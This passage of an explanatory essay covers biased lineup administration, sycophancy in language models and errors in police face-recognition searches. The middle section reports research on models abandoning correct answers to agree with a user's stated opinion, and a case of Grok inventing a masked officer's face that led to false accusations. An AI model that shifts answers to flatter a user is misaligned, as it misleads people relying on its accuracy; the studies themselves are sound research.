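*Double-blind photoarray administration as a safeguard against investigator bias* (Phillips, McAuliff and colleagues, 1999) describes an early test in which 50 witnesses watched a staged live crime with two culprits. Another 50 participants acted as administrators, each showing one witness two photo arrays that contained neither culprit. The experimenter told each administrator who the suspect was in only one of the arrays. This knowledge biased the witnesses' choices only when the administrator showed the photos one at a time and an observer was in the room. The witnesses did not report feeling more pressure to choose, so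 asking them afterward would not have exposed the bias.

Greathouse and Bull Kovera (2009), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge*, tested 234 pairs of witnesses and administrators, using lineups with and without the culprit. Administrators who knew which person was the suspect raised suspect identifications most when witnesses saw all the photos together and had received biased instructions. With biased instructions, witnesses also picked fewer fillers, which is consistent with the cues shifting picks from fillers to the suspect.

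Suspect identifications were twice as diagnostic under double-blind administration. Diagnosticity is the rate of naming guilty suspects divided by the rate of naming innocent ones, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of guilt by this ratio. Suppose it is 4 when the administrator knows who the suspect is and 8 when he does not. If half of all suspects are guilty, a named suspect is guilty 80% of the time with a ratio of 4 and 89% with a ratio of 8. If 35% are guilty, the share estimated for Houston, the figures are 68% and 81%.

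The third experiment used only culprit-absent lineups. In *Memory strength and lineup presentation moderate effects of administrator influence*, Zimmerman, Chorn and colleagues (2017) assigned 313 pairs to lineups held either 30 minutes or a week after the event. Administrators who knew which person was the suspect put more pressure on witnesses to choose him. When witnesses had waited a week and saw the photos together, they mistakenly identified the innocent suspect more often if the administrator knew who he was. The suspect's resemblance to the culprit did not change this effect, although the researchers had predicted it would.

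Phillips and colleagues found the effect only in sequential arrays, but the two later experiments found it mainly in simultaneous ones. Kovera and Evelo acknowledge that the effect's size varies considerably and that the field needs a theory to predict when it will appear. They also call double-blind administration the least studied of the eyewitness reforms. Kovera co-authored all three experiments, so they are not independent checks on one another.

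The samples were also small for such specific findings. Lindsay and Mah (2021), in *Eyewitness identification can be studied in social contexts online with large samples*, calculate that an experiment needs 214 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of false identifications from 10% to 20%. Zimmerman and colleagues' main result depends on comparing eight groups of about 39 pairs each. In both later experiments, though, steering worked best on witnesses who were likely to guess, because the instructions were biased in one and the memories were a week old in the other.

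Lindsay and Mah suspect that some police resist blind procedures because they believe they can help witnesses identify guilty suspects without much added risk to innocent ones. Steering witnesses does increase identifications of guilty suspects. But if the officer supplied the answer, the identification repeats what police already believed, and a jury that treats it as separate evidence counts the same suspicion twice.

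### Instructions that assume an answer

Even an officer who doesn't know which lineup member is the suspect can bias a witness by implying that the culprit is present. In one experiment from *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model for analyzing eyewitness identification*, some participants read that the culprit was probably in the lineup and that they "simply have to choose him". Others read that the culprit was unlikely to be there and that they should choose someone only if very certain. The first group guessed more but was not significantly better at detecting the culprit when he was there.

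Kovera and Evelo point out that a hint about which person is the suspect also implies that the culprit is present, whereas a hint that the culprit is present doesn't indicate which person he is. This may be why biased instructions and an administrator who knew who the suspect was had such a large effect together in the 2009 experiment. The instructions would have made witnesses willing to choose, and the administrator's behavior would have indicated whom to pick.

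Unbiased lineup instructions tell the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup and that they need not pick anyone. New Jersey's instruction to jurors, quoted in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, states that leaving out these lineup instructions can increase the risk of misidentification.

### Feedback after the choice

An administrator who stays quiet during the lineup can still influence how confident the witness sounds afterward. A nod or a "good" suggests that the witness chose correctly, and if the police ask about confidence only after that, the answer partly reflects the administrator's opinion. Initial confidence has the value described earlier only if the police record it before any such feedback.

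Telling lineup administrators to give no feedback may not stop them from influencing witnesses. Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001), in *Lineup Administrators' Expectations*, paired 52 witnesses to a filmed theft with 52 interviewers. They led some interviewers to believe that the thief was in a particular position in the lineup and told others nothing. The interviewers' beliefs affected the witnesses' confidence even though the interviewers had instructions to give no feedback.

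*Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* (Bell, Menne and Buchner, 2026) measured the effect of feedback on a much larger scale. Its 1,565 participants watched a video of an assault by four men and then saw four lineups, two with a culprit and two without. After each choice, an on-screen message said either that most people had given the same answer or that most had given a different one. The researchers assigned these messages at random, regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the share who rated it above 70, calculated from the published counts.

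| Participant's response | After discouraging feedback | After encouraging feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Named the culprit | 39% | 60% |
| Named an innocent suspect | 18% | 50% |
| Named a filler | 11% | 35% |
| Wrongly rejected the lineup | 15% | 44% |
| Correctly rejected the lineup | 18% | 46% |

Encouraging feedback made both correct and mistaken identifications look stronger, but it had a larger effect on mistaken ones. When half of the lineups contain the culprit, 87% of suspects identified with high confidence were guilty after discouraging feedback, compared with 77% after encouraging feedback. At Houston's estimated base rate, these figures fall to 79% and 65%.

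Bell and colleagues also estimated that feedback affected confidence more when participants had guessed. When participants had detected that the culprit was present or absent, high confidence was 28% less common after discouraging feedback than after encouraging feedback. When they had picked someone by guessing, it was 76% less common. Choices from culprit-absent lineups cannot come from detecting the culprit, so an administrator can most easily inflate confidence in those choices.

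The experiment had no group without feedback, so it cannot show how much of the difference was a boost from encouragement and how much was a drop from discouragement. The messages were also blunter than what most officers would say. They appeared on a screen in red or green and told participants what other people had supposedly answered.

### What goes into the file

A lineup record can be biased even if the witness is not. In *Administrator blindness affects the recording of eyewitness lineup outcomes* (Berry and Rodriguez, 2019), 488 students showed a lineup to a witness who was secretly following the researchers' script. The script determined whether the witness picked the suspect or a filler, and with high or low confidence, so any difference in how the same response was recorded came from the students.

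Students who knew who the suspect was recorded 25% fewer filler identifications than suspect identifications, while students who did not know recorded both about equally often. The students who did not know also took more notes and wrote down more of what the witness said about confidence. When students who knew described the witness's confidence, independent readers of their notes judged the witness to be surer about the suspect than about the filler.

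*Improving Eyewitness-Identification Evidence Through Double-Blind Lineup Administration* describes a related bias in which administrators who know which lineup member is the suspect more readily treat a tentative remark as a positive identification when it concerns the suspect than when it concerns a filler. If the suspect is number two, the administrator may record "it might be number two" as an identification, but treat "it might be number five" as a rejection or leave it out. The record that a court later reads then shows fewer mistakes than the witness made. This is one reason Kovera and Evelo want police to record the whole procedure on video.

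### What blinding does not prevent

A lineup administrator who does not know who the suspect is may still influence the witness. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021) describes two experiments in which researchers told witnesses that the administrator did not know who the suspect was. The administrator, who was working for the researchers, then made remarks such as "It seems like you keep coming back to Number 2." The lineups did not contain the culprit. In the first experiment, all 77 witnesses made an identification. In the second, 238 witnesses could also reject the lineup. The remarks still influenced the witnesses' choices and confidence.

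The researchers scripted these remarks, so the experiments show that a blind administrator can steer a witness but don't measure how often it happens. The harm also differs, because a blind administrator has no reason to favor the suspect over the fillers. In a fair lineup, most of the resulting mistakes should therefore fall on fillers, whom police know to be innocent.

Blinding can also fail in practice. Lindsay and Mah note that officers in small cities may recognize the suspect, and sometimes the fillers too. Kovera and Evelo mention colleagues who know the suspect walking into the room before the procedure is over. One solution is to stop the administrator from seeing the faces. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* describes an experiment in which researchers covered the administrator's screen so that only the lineup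 members' numbers were visible, and varied the suspect's position so that administrators could not learn it. Lindsay and Mah would go further and consider letting a computer run the lineup, which removes the conversation.

### Prompts that contain the operator's hypothesis

People who consult a language model often have an answer in mind, and many put it in the prompt. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2025 in which a statement of the form "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

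A rate like this can mislead, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, controlled for this by replaying each conversation twice. Both replays contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a request to answer again, but only one included a line in which the user disagreed. The effect of that line is the difference between the two rates of switching. They ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

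The first set of questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had done something morally wrong. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini switched its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user mildly challenged the answer without offering another, it switched only 5 points more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more susceptible to the challenge (22 points) than to the opinion (13 points), and Claude Opus 5's switching rate did not change under either. Across the models, susceptibility to opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to challenges, so an operator cannot infer from a low score on one that a model will score low on the other.

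The effect of both kinds of pressure was nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model had given varying answers when asked repeatedly than on questions it had answered the same way all 21 times. Similarly, lineup administrators had the most influence on witnesses with week-old memories. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) explains that a model changes its answer when the influence of a suggestion outweighs how firmly it held the answer, so the rate of change depends on both.

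However, even on questions Claude Sonnet 5 had answered consistently, a stated opinion raised its rate of switching by 17.5 points. For example, it said all 21 times that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, then called it wrong after one line of disagreement.

Moral questions do not show whether switching makes answers worse, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through many rounds. A contrary opinion raised Haiku 4.5's rate of switching by 68 to 75 points, and it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, corrected wrong answers much more often than it abandoned right ones, and under most of the polite objections the share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15% to at least 70%. An objection can be useful if it makes a model check its work, but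 an operator who sees only the changed answer cannot tell whether the model did so or simply gave in. Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no reasoning before the reply, so the results may not hold for the same models given time to think.

A model's general ability does not reliably protect it from being swayed by a suggested answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports experiments in which the prompt presented a wrong answer as the user's opinion and gave reasons for it, some drawn from another model's mistakes on the same exercise. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without these suggestions but were highly vulnerable to them. An operator who pastes in one model's reasoning and asks a second model to check it creates much the same situation.

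### Advice and a model's confidence

Huang and Zhang measured only answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) also measured confidence, mainly in Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked Gemma to choose between two latitudes for a city and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. They then gave it advice from a supposed second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final answer. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

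When Gemma's first answer was hidden, advice against it changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Gemma switched answers more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 0.77, even when the adviser was said to be right only 50% of the time, which makes advice on a two-way choice worthless. Advice that agreed with Gemma changed its confidence by roughly the right amount, 1.1 times what Bayes' rule would justify.

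The counterpart of an officer's "good" therefore did little to inflate confidence in this experiment. Showing Gemma its earlier answer raised its confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its confidence rose without any feedback, whereas a witness who becomes surer after choosing may be responding to the officer.

The adviser here was another model, not the user, but *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that this may matter less than expected. Models often moved toward an answer asserted in the prompt, whether or not it was presented as the user's own belief. When the user and an apparently reliable source disagreed, models more often sided with the source. Part of what looks like deference to the user may therefore be a tendency to treat any claim in the prompt as evidence. If so, an operator does not solve the problem by deleting "I think" and leaving the claim.

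### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Neutral wording has the most direct support. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions as statements with the same content, such as a plain claim, a belief or a firm conviction. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two of these models score the replies for excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher for these faults than replies to questions, and scores were higher when the statements were more confident.

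They then tried several ways of reducing the problem. The figures below are estimates from their statistical model, on which lower means less sycophantic.

| Treatment of a statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Answering model first rewrites it as a question | 0.16 |
| Separate model rewrites it and passes on only the question | −0.55 |

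Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less, and less than the plain instruction not to be sycophantic. This is consistent with the claim itself causing much of the sycophancy. But the questions had no clear right answers, so the experiment does not show that rewriting makes answers more accurate. A question such as "Is this clause unenforceable?" still reveals what the operator suspects. Huang and Zhang found that, on yes-or-no questions, user pressure tended to push models toward the word "no", whichever way the question was phrased. Asking the question both ways removes only part of that bias.

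There is weaker evidence that an explicit "none of these" option helps. Bell and colleagues warned participants that the culprit might be absent and gave them a button to reject the lineup, but participants still chose someone from 54% of the culprit-absent lineups. In the Arctic experiment described earlier, models could abstain but did so only slightly more often when the right answer was missing. Neither Huang and Zhang nor Kumaran and colleagues offered such an option in their experiments on leading prompts, so the idea that it would help a model resist an operator's wrong hypothesis is an inference from lineups.

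The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes close to testing a fresh session. With no advice in the prompt, hiding Gemma's first answer removed almost all of its overconfidence. When the prompt contained contrary advice, Gemma switched answers in 85% of cases with its first answer hidden, compared with 39% with it visible. A fresh session should therefore help if the operator leaves the hypothesis out, but could make things worse if the operator pastes it back in. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested a related method on six open models, presenting a model's answer as the user's, and this reduced overconfidence. The models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from a user.

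The closest equivalent of a double-blind administrator would be a colleague who writes the query without knowing what the operator suspects. The evidence that this helps comes from lineups. Dubois and colleagues' separate rewriting model is similar in that the answering model never received the original claim. But the rewriting model did receive it, and a person who knows the hypothesis might reveal it in the query. A colleague who doesn't know the hypothesis, though, may leave out a fact the model needs and so turn a good question into a malformed one.

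The colleague also should not press the model for a different answer. The mild challenge that moved Haiku 4.5 by 22 points did not state what the answer should be, much like the blind administrator's remark about Number 2. Saving the first answer word for word before anyone replies is safer. A chat log does this automatically, but an operator who summarizes the log may still turn "possibly consistent with" into "confirms", as the students who knew the suspect did with the scripted witness. None of these studies tested whether this happens with model outputs.

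An operator can also copy Huang and Zhang's control. Police should not show a witness the same suspect twice, but an operator can ask a model a question in separate sessions, once without the operator's hypothesis and once with the opposite one. If the answer changes to match the prompt, it is poor evidence for what the operator believed. If it stays the same, the hypothesis probably did not produce it, though the answer can still be wrong if the question had no right one.

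## Face searches that return a candidate whether or not the person is on file

Police run a face search when they have a picture of an unknown person and want a name. The operator submits the picture, called the probe image, and software compares it with a gallery of photographs of known people. The software returns a candidate list, which ranks the gallery faces that most resemble the probe. British police search a gallery of more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

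If the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, the search is malformed in the same way as a police lineup that doesn't include the culprit. In a lineup, police can tell that a witness is wrong if they pick a filler, because fillers are known to be innocent, but a face search has no equivalent check.

### From a photograph to a ranked list

The software first detects the face in the probe image, then crops and aligns it. A neural network turns the result into a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person usually produce vectors closer together than photographs of different people do. The system stores a vector for every gallery photograph, so it computes only one new vector per search.

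It then compares the new vector with every stored one. FaceNet, an open-source system from Google, uses the straight-line distance between them:

*dᵢ* = ‖*x* − *gᵢ*‖

Here *x* is the probe's vector and *gᵢ* is the vector of the *i*-th gallery photograph. A smaller distance means a closer resemblance. Many commercial systems instead report a similarity score, where a higher score means a closer resemblance. The software sorts the gallery by distance or score and returns the top of the list.

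The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, describes two settings that control the candidate list. They are the number of top matches to return and a threshold, which is the minimum score a face needs to appear. If the person is on file, an accurate system should list them, preferably first. If the person is not on file, no candidate should score above the threshold.

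A face search system without a score threshold returns a candidate even when the person is not on file, because some face in the gallery always scores highest, even if all ten million are strangers. Ranking first therefore shows only that the other faces in the gallery scored lower. Clare Garvie writes in a 2023 guide for NACDL, an association of American defense lawyers, that candidate lists range from no photographs to hundreds, depending partly on how the agency has configured the system.

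### Why a 93% match is not a 93% chance

A similarity score measures how alike two images are, not how likely they are to show the same person. The NACDL guide quotes a description of a 75% match as "the equivalent of an eyewitness saying they are 75% sure". That comparison is wrong because a witness who is 75% sure is estimating, however badly, the chance of being right.

The scale of the scores is also partly the vendor's choice. If a vendor whose scores run from 0 to 1 squared every score, a 93% match would become an 86% match, but the ranking would stay the same, and so would every correct and mistaken identification. So a 93% match in one company's product may not mean the same thing as a 93% match in another's.

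The chance that two images show the same person depends on how many other people are on file, although the resemblance between the images does not. A stranger who scores 93% is rare in a gallery of a thousand but may be routine in a gallery of ten million. To convert a score into a probability, an operator would need to know how often images of two different people score that high, how large the gallery is, and how often the people police search for are in it (the base rate in Bayes' rule).

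### Two error rates and the size of the gallery

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face search software. It uses two error rates, which correspond to the two kinds of lineup:

- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on file that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people on file that fail to return the right person, either because the score is below the threshold or because the person ranks too low to make the list.

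A higher threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, just as a stricter criterion does for a witness. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) distinguishes "identification", which uses a threshold above zero, from "investigation", which sets the threshold at zero. In investigation mode every search returns candidates, so the false positive rate is 100%. An accuracy figure for that mode can describe only searches for people who are on file, much like a witness's score on only lineups that include the culprit.

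A threshold that works for a small gallery can fail for a large one. If *f* is the chance that a single comparison between two different people passes the threshold, and *N* is the number of people in the gallery, then a search for someone who is not on file produces *N* × *f* false matches on average. The chance of at least one is

False positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᴺ*

This is the formula for the chance of naming someone from a culprit-absent lineup, with *N* in place of six. The table shows the results for two false match rates. The numbers are illustrative and based on the assumption that comparisons are independent, which is not quite true when a gallery includes relatives or several photographs of one person.

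| People in the gallery | Average false matches, at 1 per million comparisons | Chance of an empty list, at 1 per million | Chance of an empty list, at 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 90% |

At one false match per million comparisons, searching a gallery of ten million for a person who is not on file yields ten false matches on average. The correct result, an empty list, occurs about once in 22,000 such searches. If the agency returns only the top candidate, the operator sees just one of the false matches.

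Police in London and South Wales use software from the Japanese company NEC to compare passersby with a watchlist, and in testing, false matches were more common with a larger watchlist. Computer Weekly reported that in the National Physical Laboratory (2023) evaluation, at a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of a false match was one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces. With 1,000 faces, it was one in 60,000. If the chance of a false match per face stayed the same in a gallery of ten million, about 15% of searches for people not on file would return a false match. Police rarely get a probe image as good as those from a well-placed camera.

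Error rates can also differ greatly between groups of people at the same threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test covered the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search custody photographs. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, reports false positive identification rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. A search for a Black person who was not on file was therefore nearly 140 times as likely to return a false candidate as the same search for a white person.

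The consequences for an operator depend on what share of the people searched are on file. Suppose that share is one in ten and the system finds 90% of those who are on file. When a search returns a candidate, the person searched is on file more than 99% of the time if they are white and about 65% of the time if they are Black, but the operator sees the same screen in both cases.

### What the NIST figures cover

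On good photographs, the best systems now make very few errors. ID Tech Wire put NEC's false negative identification rate in NIST's July 2024 results at 0.15%, or about one missed person in 670. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August that it led NIST's mugshot tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people, and that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Singal (2026) reported the same month, in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, that the gaps between vendors are also narrowing. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October NIST began requiring new entrants to show a minimum accuracy at comparing two photographs before it would test them on searches.

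These tests use thresholds strict enough for large galleries. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025), a talk given at a NIST conference for the vendor ROC, shows false negative rates for mugshot searches with the false positive identification rate held at 0.3%. By the formula above, a gallery of 12 million can meet that limit only if no more than about one comparison in four billion produces a false match, and the best algorithms are far better at this than any witness.

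NIST's 2020 report attributes its low error rates to "mostly excellent" mugshots, which an attendant took with the subjects' cooperation. A camera above a shop door has none of these advantages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives an error rate of about one in 1,000 in controlled settings, depending on conditions, and says that accuracy on surveillance images is much lower and harder to measure.

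A 2017 NIST study tested poorer images, taken from video, in which many faces were small, unevenly lit or turned away from the camera. NIST limited the galleries to 48,000 images because the poor quality reduced accuracy so much, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images*. Klare asked NIST to add that test set to its continuing evaluation, which as of April 2025 had no benchmark for such unconstrained images. He also believed algorithms were still improving fastest on these images. Several algorithms searching with a side view of a face could already rank the right person first in a gallery of 1.6 million about 95% of the time, although the side views were controlled mugshots. Current software is therefore probably more accurate than the 2017 results suggest, but less accurate in police use than the mugshot results suggest.

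NIST's test set once accidentally included some malformed queries. When researchers removed them, every algorithm's false negative rate fell (NIST, 2021). The removed images were mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs hanging on a wall behind the person. Removing them was sensible in a test meant to compare algorithms, but the lower rates apply only to an agency that screens its own probe images equally well.

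### A face search system against eyewitnesses

A 2024 experiment used footage closer to what police have. Psychologists showed 237 people six videos of real robberies, break-ins and purse snatchings, three clear and three unclear. After each video, participants saw a six-person lineup that contained either the culprit's mugshot or an innocent suspect chosen for his resemblance to the culprit. The psychologists also gave FaceNet the culprit's face from each video's frames and had it measure the distance between that face and every face in the same lineups.

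| | Guilty suspect identified | Innocent suspect identified | Named suspect guilty, 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, clear videos | 43% | 11% | 80% |
| FaceNet, unclear videos | 39% | 15% | 72% |
| Participants, clear videos | 34% | 15% | 69% |
| Participants, unclear videos | 24% | 28% | 46% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule to the published rates. FaceNet did better than the participants in both conditions, as expected, because it had the culprit's picture while they had only their memories. Its distances ran from about 0.7 to 1.6, with lower distances meaning stronger matches, and it made no mistakes below 1.1. Scores can therefore help operators judge accuracy even though they are not probabilities.

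This result does not yet justify trusting a strong match in a police search. The frames came from only six videos, so hundreds of correct matches may reflect just a few easily recognized faces. FaceNet also compared each frame with only six people. In a search of millions, many more strangers could fall below 1.1, and the experiment did not measure how many would. The researchers called for replications with other systems, including those police use.

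They also raised the possibility that searches for a culprit who is not on file will disappear. Clearview AI has collected tens of billions of face images from the internet and was expected to have nearly everyone on file. But the NACDL guide points out that a larger database also contains more people who look alike. Even if more searches included the culprit, each would also include more convincing wrong candidates, and an internet photograph may carry a false name.

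### Probe images that are not the person's face

In the cases described so far, the probe image was a real photograph of the person police wanted. Some police departments have submitted other kinds of images. The software processes them as usual, and nothing in the candidate list shows that the query was malformed.

In April 2017, a security camera in a New York drugstore recorded a man apparently stealing beer. The image was heavily pixelated, and a search with it returned no useful matches. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with a high-quality photograph of Harrelson instead. CBS News' *NYPD Used Woody Harrelson Photo To Find Lookalike Beer Thief* reports that this search returned several possible matches and led to one arrest. The detectives had searched for people on file who looked like Harrelson, but they treated the results as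 if they had searched for the thief. Two people who each look like Harrelson may not look much like each other. The published accounts do not establish whether the arrested man was the thief. The New York Police Department also used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to search for a man wanted for assault.

By 2019, at least half a dozen American police departments allowed face searches with sketches drawn from a witness's description. In a 2013 experiment, Scott Klum and colleagues used sketches to search a gallery of 10,000 photographs with Cognitec software, which returned 200 candidates each time. The right person was always in the gallery, but appeared among the 200 candidates for only 4.1% of hand-drawn forensic sketches and 6.7% of composites. Choosing 200 people at random would have included that person 2% of the time.

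In 2014, NIST tested face searches using sketches that artists drew while looking at the mugshot itself. The best algorithm still left the right person out of its top 50 candidates in 73% of searches of a database of 640,000 people. A witness's sketch adds errors of memory and description to the artist's own, and a person reviewing the candidates has only that sketch to check them against.

The NACDL guide lists ways officers edited photographs of faces in real investigations. They pasted another person's eyes over closed ones, replaced an open mouth and chin with the lower half of a face found online, and merged poor images of two people. In one New York case, a photograph of a man looking to the side returned no leads, but after detectives edited in eyes that faced the camera, the search returned a possible match. The record does not show whether the match was correct. Part of any resemblance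 may come from the person whose eyes were added, and the match score covers the borrowed parts along with the real ones.

In 2017, the company Parabon NanoLabs generated a face from DNA for police investigating a 1990 murder in California. Three years later, a detective asked a regional intelligence center to run the picture through face recognition. WIRED revealed the request in 2024 and documented no identification from it. DNA can indicate a person's sex, ancestry and probable eye color, but current methods cannot recover the exact shape of a face. A search with such a picture would mostly return people who share those broad traits, ranked by their similarity to facial details that the prediction software added without evidence from the DNA.

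Anyone can now invent a face with an image generator. When the FBI released blurred pictures of a suspect in the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people online posted "enhanced" versions, some with visibly different clothing or a different chin. After a masked immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the officer's mask, and it produced a realistic face. Posts then gave the officer a name, and people accused two men with that name, a newspaper publisher and a gun shop owner, neither of whom was the officer.

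Neither case is a documented police search, and nobody has shown that the name in the second came from a face search. But both show how easily an operator could now obtain a clean probe image of a face that no camera recorded. Many faces fit the visible part of a masked one, and an image generator produces one of them without marking which parts are invented.

### Three ways to refuse a search

Before the search begins, a quality gate rejects any probe image that is too small, blurred or dark, or in which the face is turned away. Klare argues that when every leading algorithm fails on the same poor image, an agency can often do no better than flag and reject it. The NACDL guide notes that the United States has no universal minimum standard for image quality.

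Quality gates have become harder to justify as algorithms have improved. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that, in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, images with poor quality scores could still match. A strict gate may therefore discard searches that would have found the right person. It also would not stop a search that used an excellent photograph of Harrelson or a sharp AI-generated face. An operator whose real but blurred picture is rejected may even be encouraged to find a cleaner substitute.

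A threshold acts after the comparison and lets the system return an empty list. Unlike a quality gate, it protects against ordinary strangers. It may also stop some substitutes, since a lookalike's photograph often matches nobody closely. An agency has to set the threshold for its own gallery, raise it as the gallery grows, and accept that the system will miss some people who are on file.

British police forces complained that a more accurate version of their face search system produced fewer potential suspects, and Wilding and Boffey report that the forces successfully lobbied to use the version known to be biased. Removing false matches would also shorten the list of suspects, so the complaint alone does not show that the more accurate version was worse. To show that, the forces would have needed to know how many of the lost candidates were the right person. The Home Office has since selected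 an IDEMIA algorithm for a new national service.

An empty list is also ambiguous, like a language model's "I don't know". The person may not be on file, or may be on file but unrecognizable in that picture. The New York detectives treated an empty result as a problem with the image and replaced the image. A system could report the image's quality alongside the empty list, so that the operator knows which explanation is more likely.

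Bans on certain types of probe image cover cases the other two miss, because a ban can exclude celebrity photographs, sketches, DNA predictions and generated features even when they are sharp and score well. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's user guide, for example, says to use a photograph of a real person. Edits are harder to rule on. Cropping or brightening a picture uses information the camera recorded, while adding an eye or a chin does not. Rotating a face with 3D software falls in between because the software estimates the hidden side.

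Software cannot reliably enforce such a ban, because a finished image may carry no trace of how someone made it. The agency has to keep the original picture and every edited version, and reviewers have to compare candidates with the original. It is a separate problem how reviewers judge those candidates and how an on-screen score sways them.

An agency can use a version of the blank lineup to test whether its face search returns no one when the person is not on file. It can photograph volunteers who are not in the gallery, using the kind of cameras that supply its real probe images, and run a search on each photo. Any candidate returned is wrong, so the share of searches that return one gives the false positive identification rate for that gallery, threshold and image quality.

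## Photo lineups built on a face-search result

After a face search produces a name, police often put that person's photograph in a lineup and show it to a witness. If the witness picks it, that does not independently confirm the search result, because the search and the witness both relied on resemblance to the culprit. If the search found an innocent lookalike, the witness may well make the same mistake.

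The fillers add to the problem because police choose them to fit a description or to look roughly like the suspect, whereas the software may have picked the suspect out of millions of people because he resembles a picture of the culprit. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, argues that fillers chosen to resemble such a suspect will resemble the culprit even less than he does. The fairness test that researchers used on Houston's lineups could miss this because it relies only on the written description.

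Lineup researcher Gary Wells told the Washington Post for *Arrested by AI* (2025) that face-search software may find someone many people could not tell apart from the culprit. "Of course they're going to pick him," Wells said.

### Why the lineup adds so little

Two tests are independent if a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely. Phone records can correct a face search because they do not depend on what the suspect looks like. A lineup does depend on the suspect's appearance, so applying Bayes' rule requires the chance that a witness picks an innocent suspect *who was chosen for his resemblance to the culprit*, which is higher than the chance for an ordinary innocent suspect.

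A 2008 experiment by Megreya and Burton, described in Kovera's *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023), gives some idea of how much less an identification means when an innocent suspect is a lookalike. Participants compared a person standing in front of them with ten photographs. When the person's picture was among the ten, 66.9% picked it. When it was not, 37.8% picked somebody else. In a fair array, an innocent suspect would receive a tenth of those mistaken choices, or 3.8%, so being picked would multiply the odds of guilt by 66.9 ÷ 3.8, or about 18. If the innocent suspect were a lookalike who drew all the mistaken choices, being picked would multiply the odds by only 66.9 ÷ 37.8, or about 1.8.

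| Chance that the suspect is guilty before the lineup | After a pick, fair array | After a pick, lookalike draws every mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 91% | 49% |
| 10% | 66% | 16% |
| 4% | 42% | 7% |

The figures in the last column are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often witnesses mistakenly pick a lookalike found by a face search. If witnesses could not tell the lookalike from the culprit at all, they would pick him as often as they would pick the culprit, and the lineup would add no evidence about whether he was the culprit.

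The table's top row uses the estimated base rate for Houston's lineups. A suspect found only through a face search may start with a lower probability of guilt, because he is the culprit only if the culprit was on file, the software listed him, and the person reviewing the list chose him. If those chances were 50%, 80% and 50%, the suspect would be guilty 20% of the time. The 4% in the bottom row comes from James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, who is quoted in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) as saying that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. His figure was a guess, and a search with a clear photograph could do far better.

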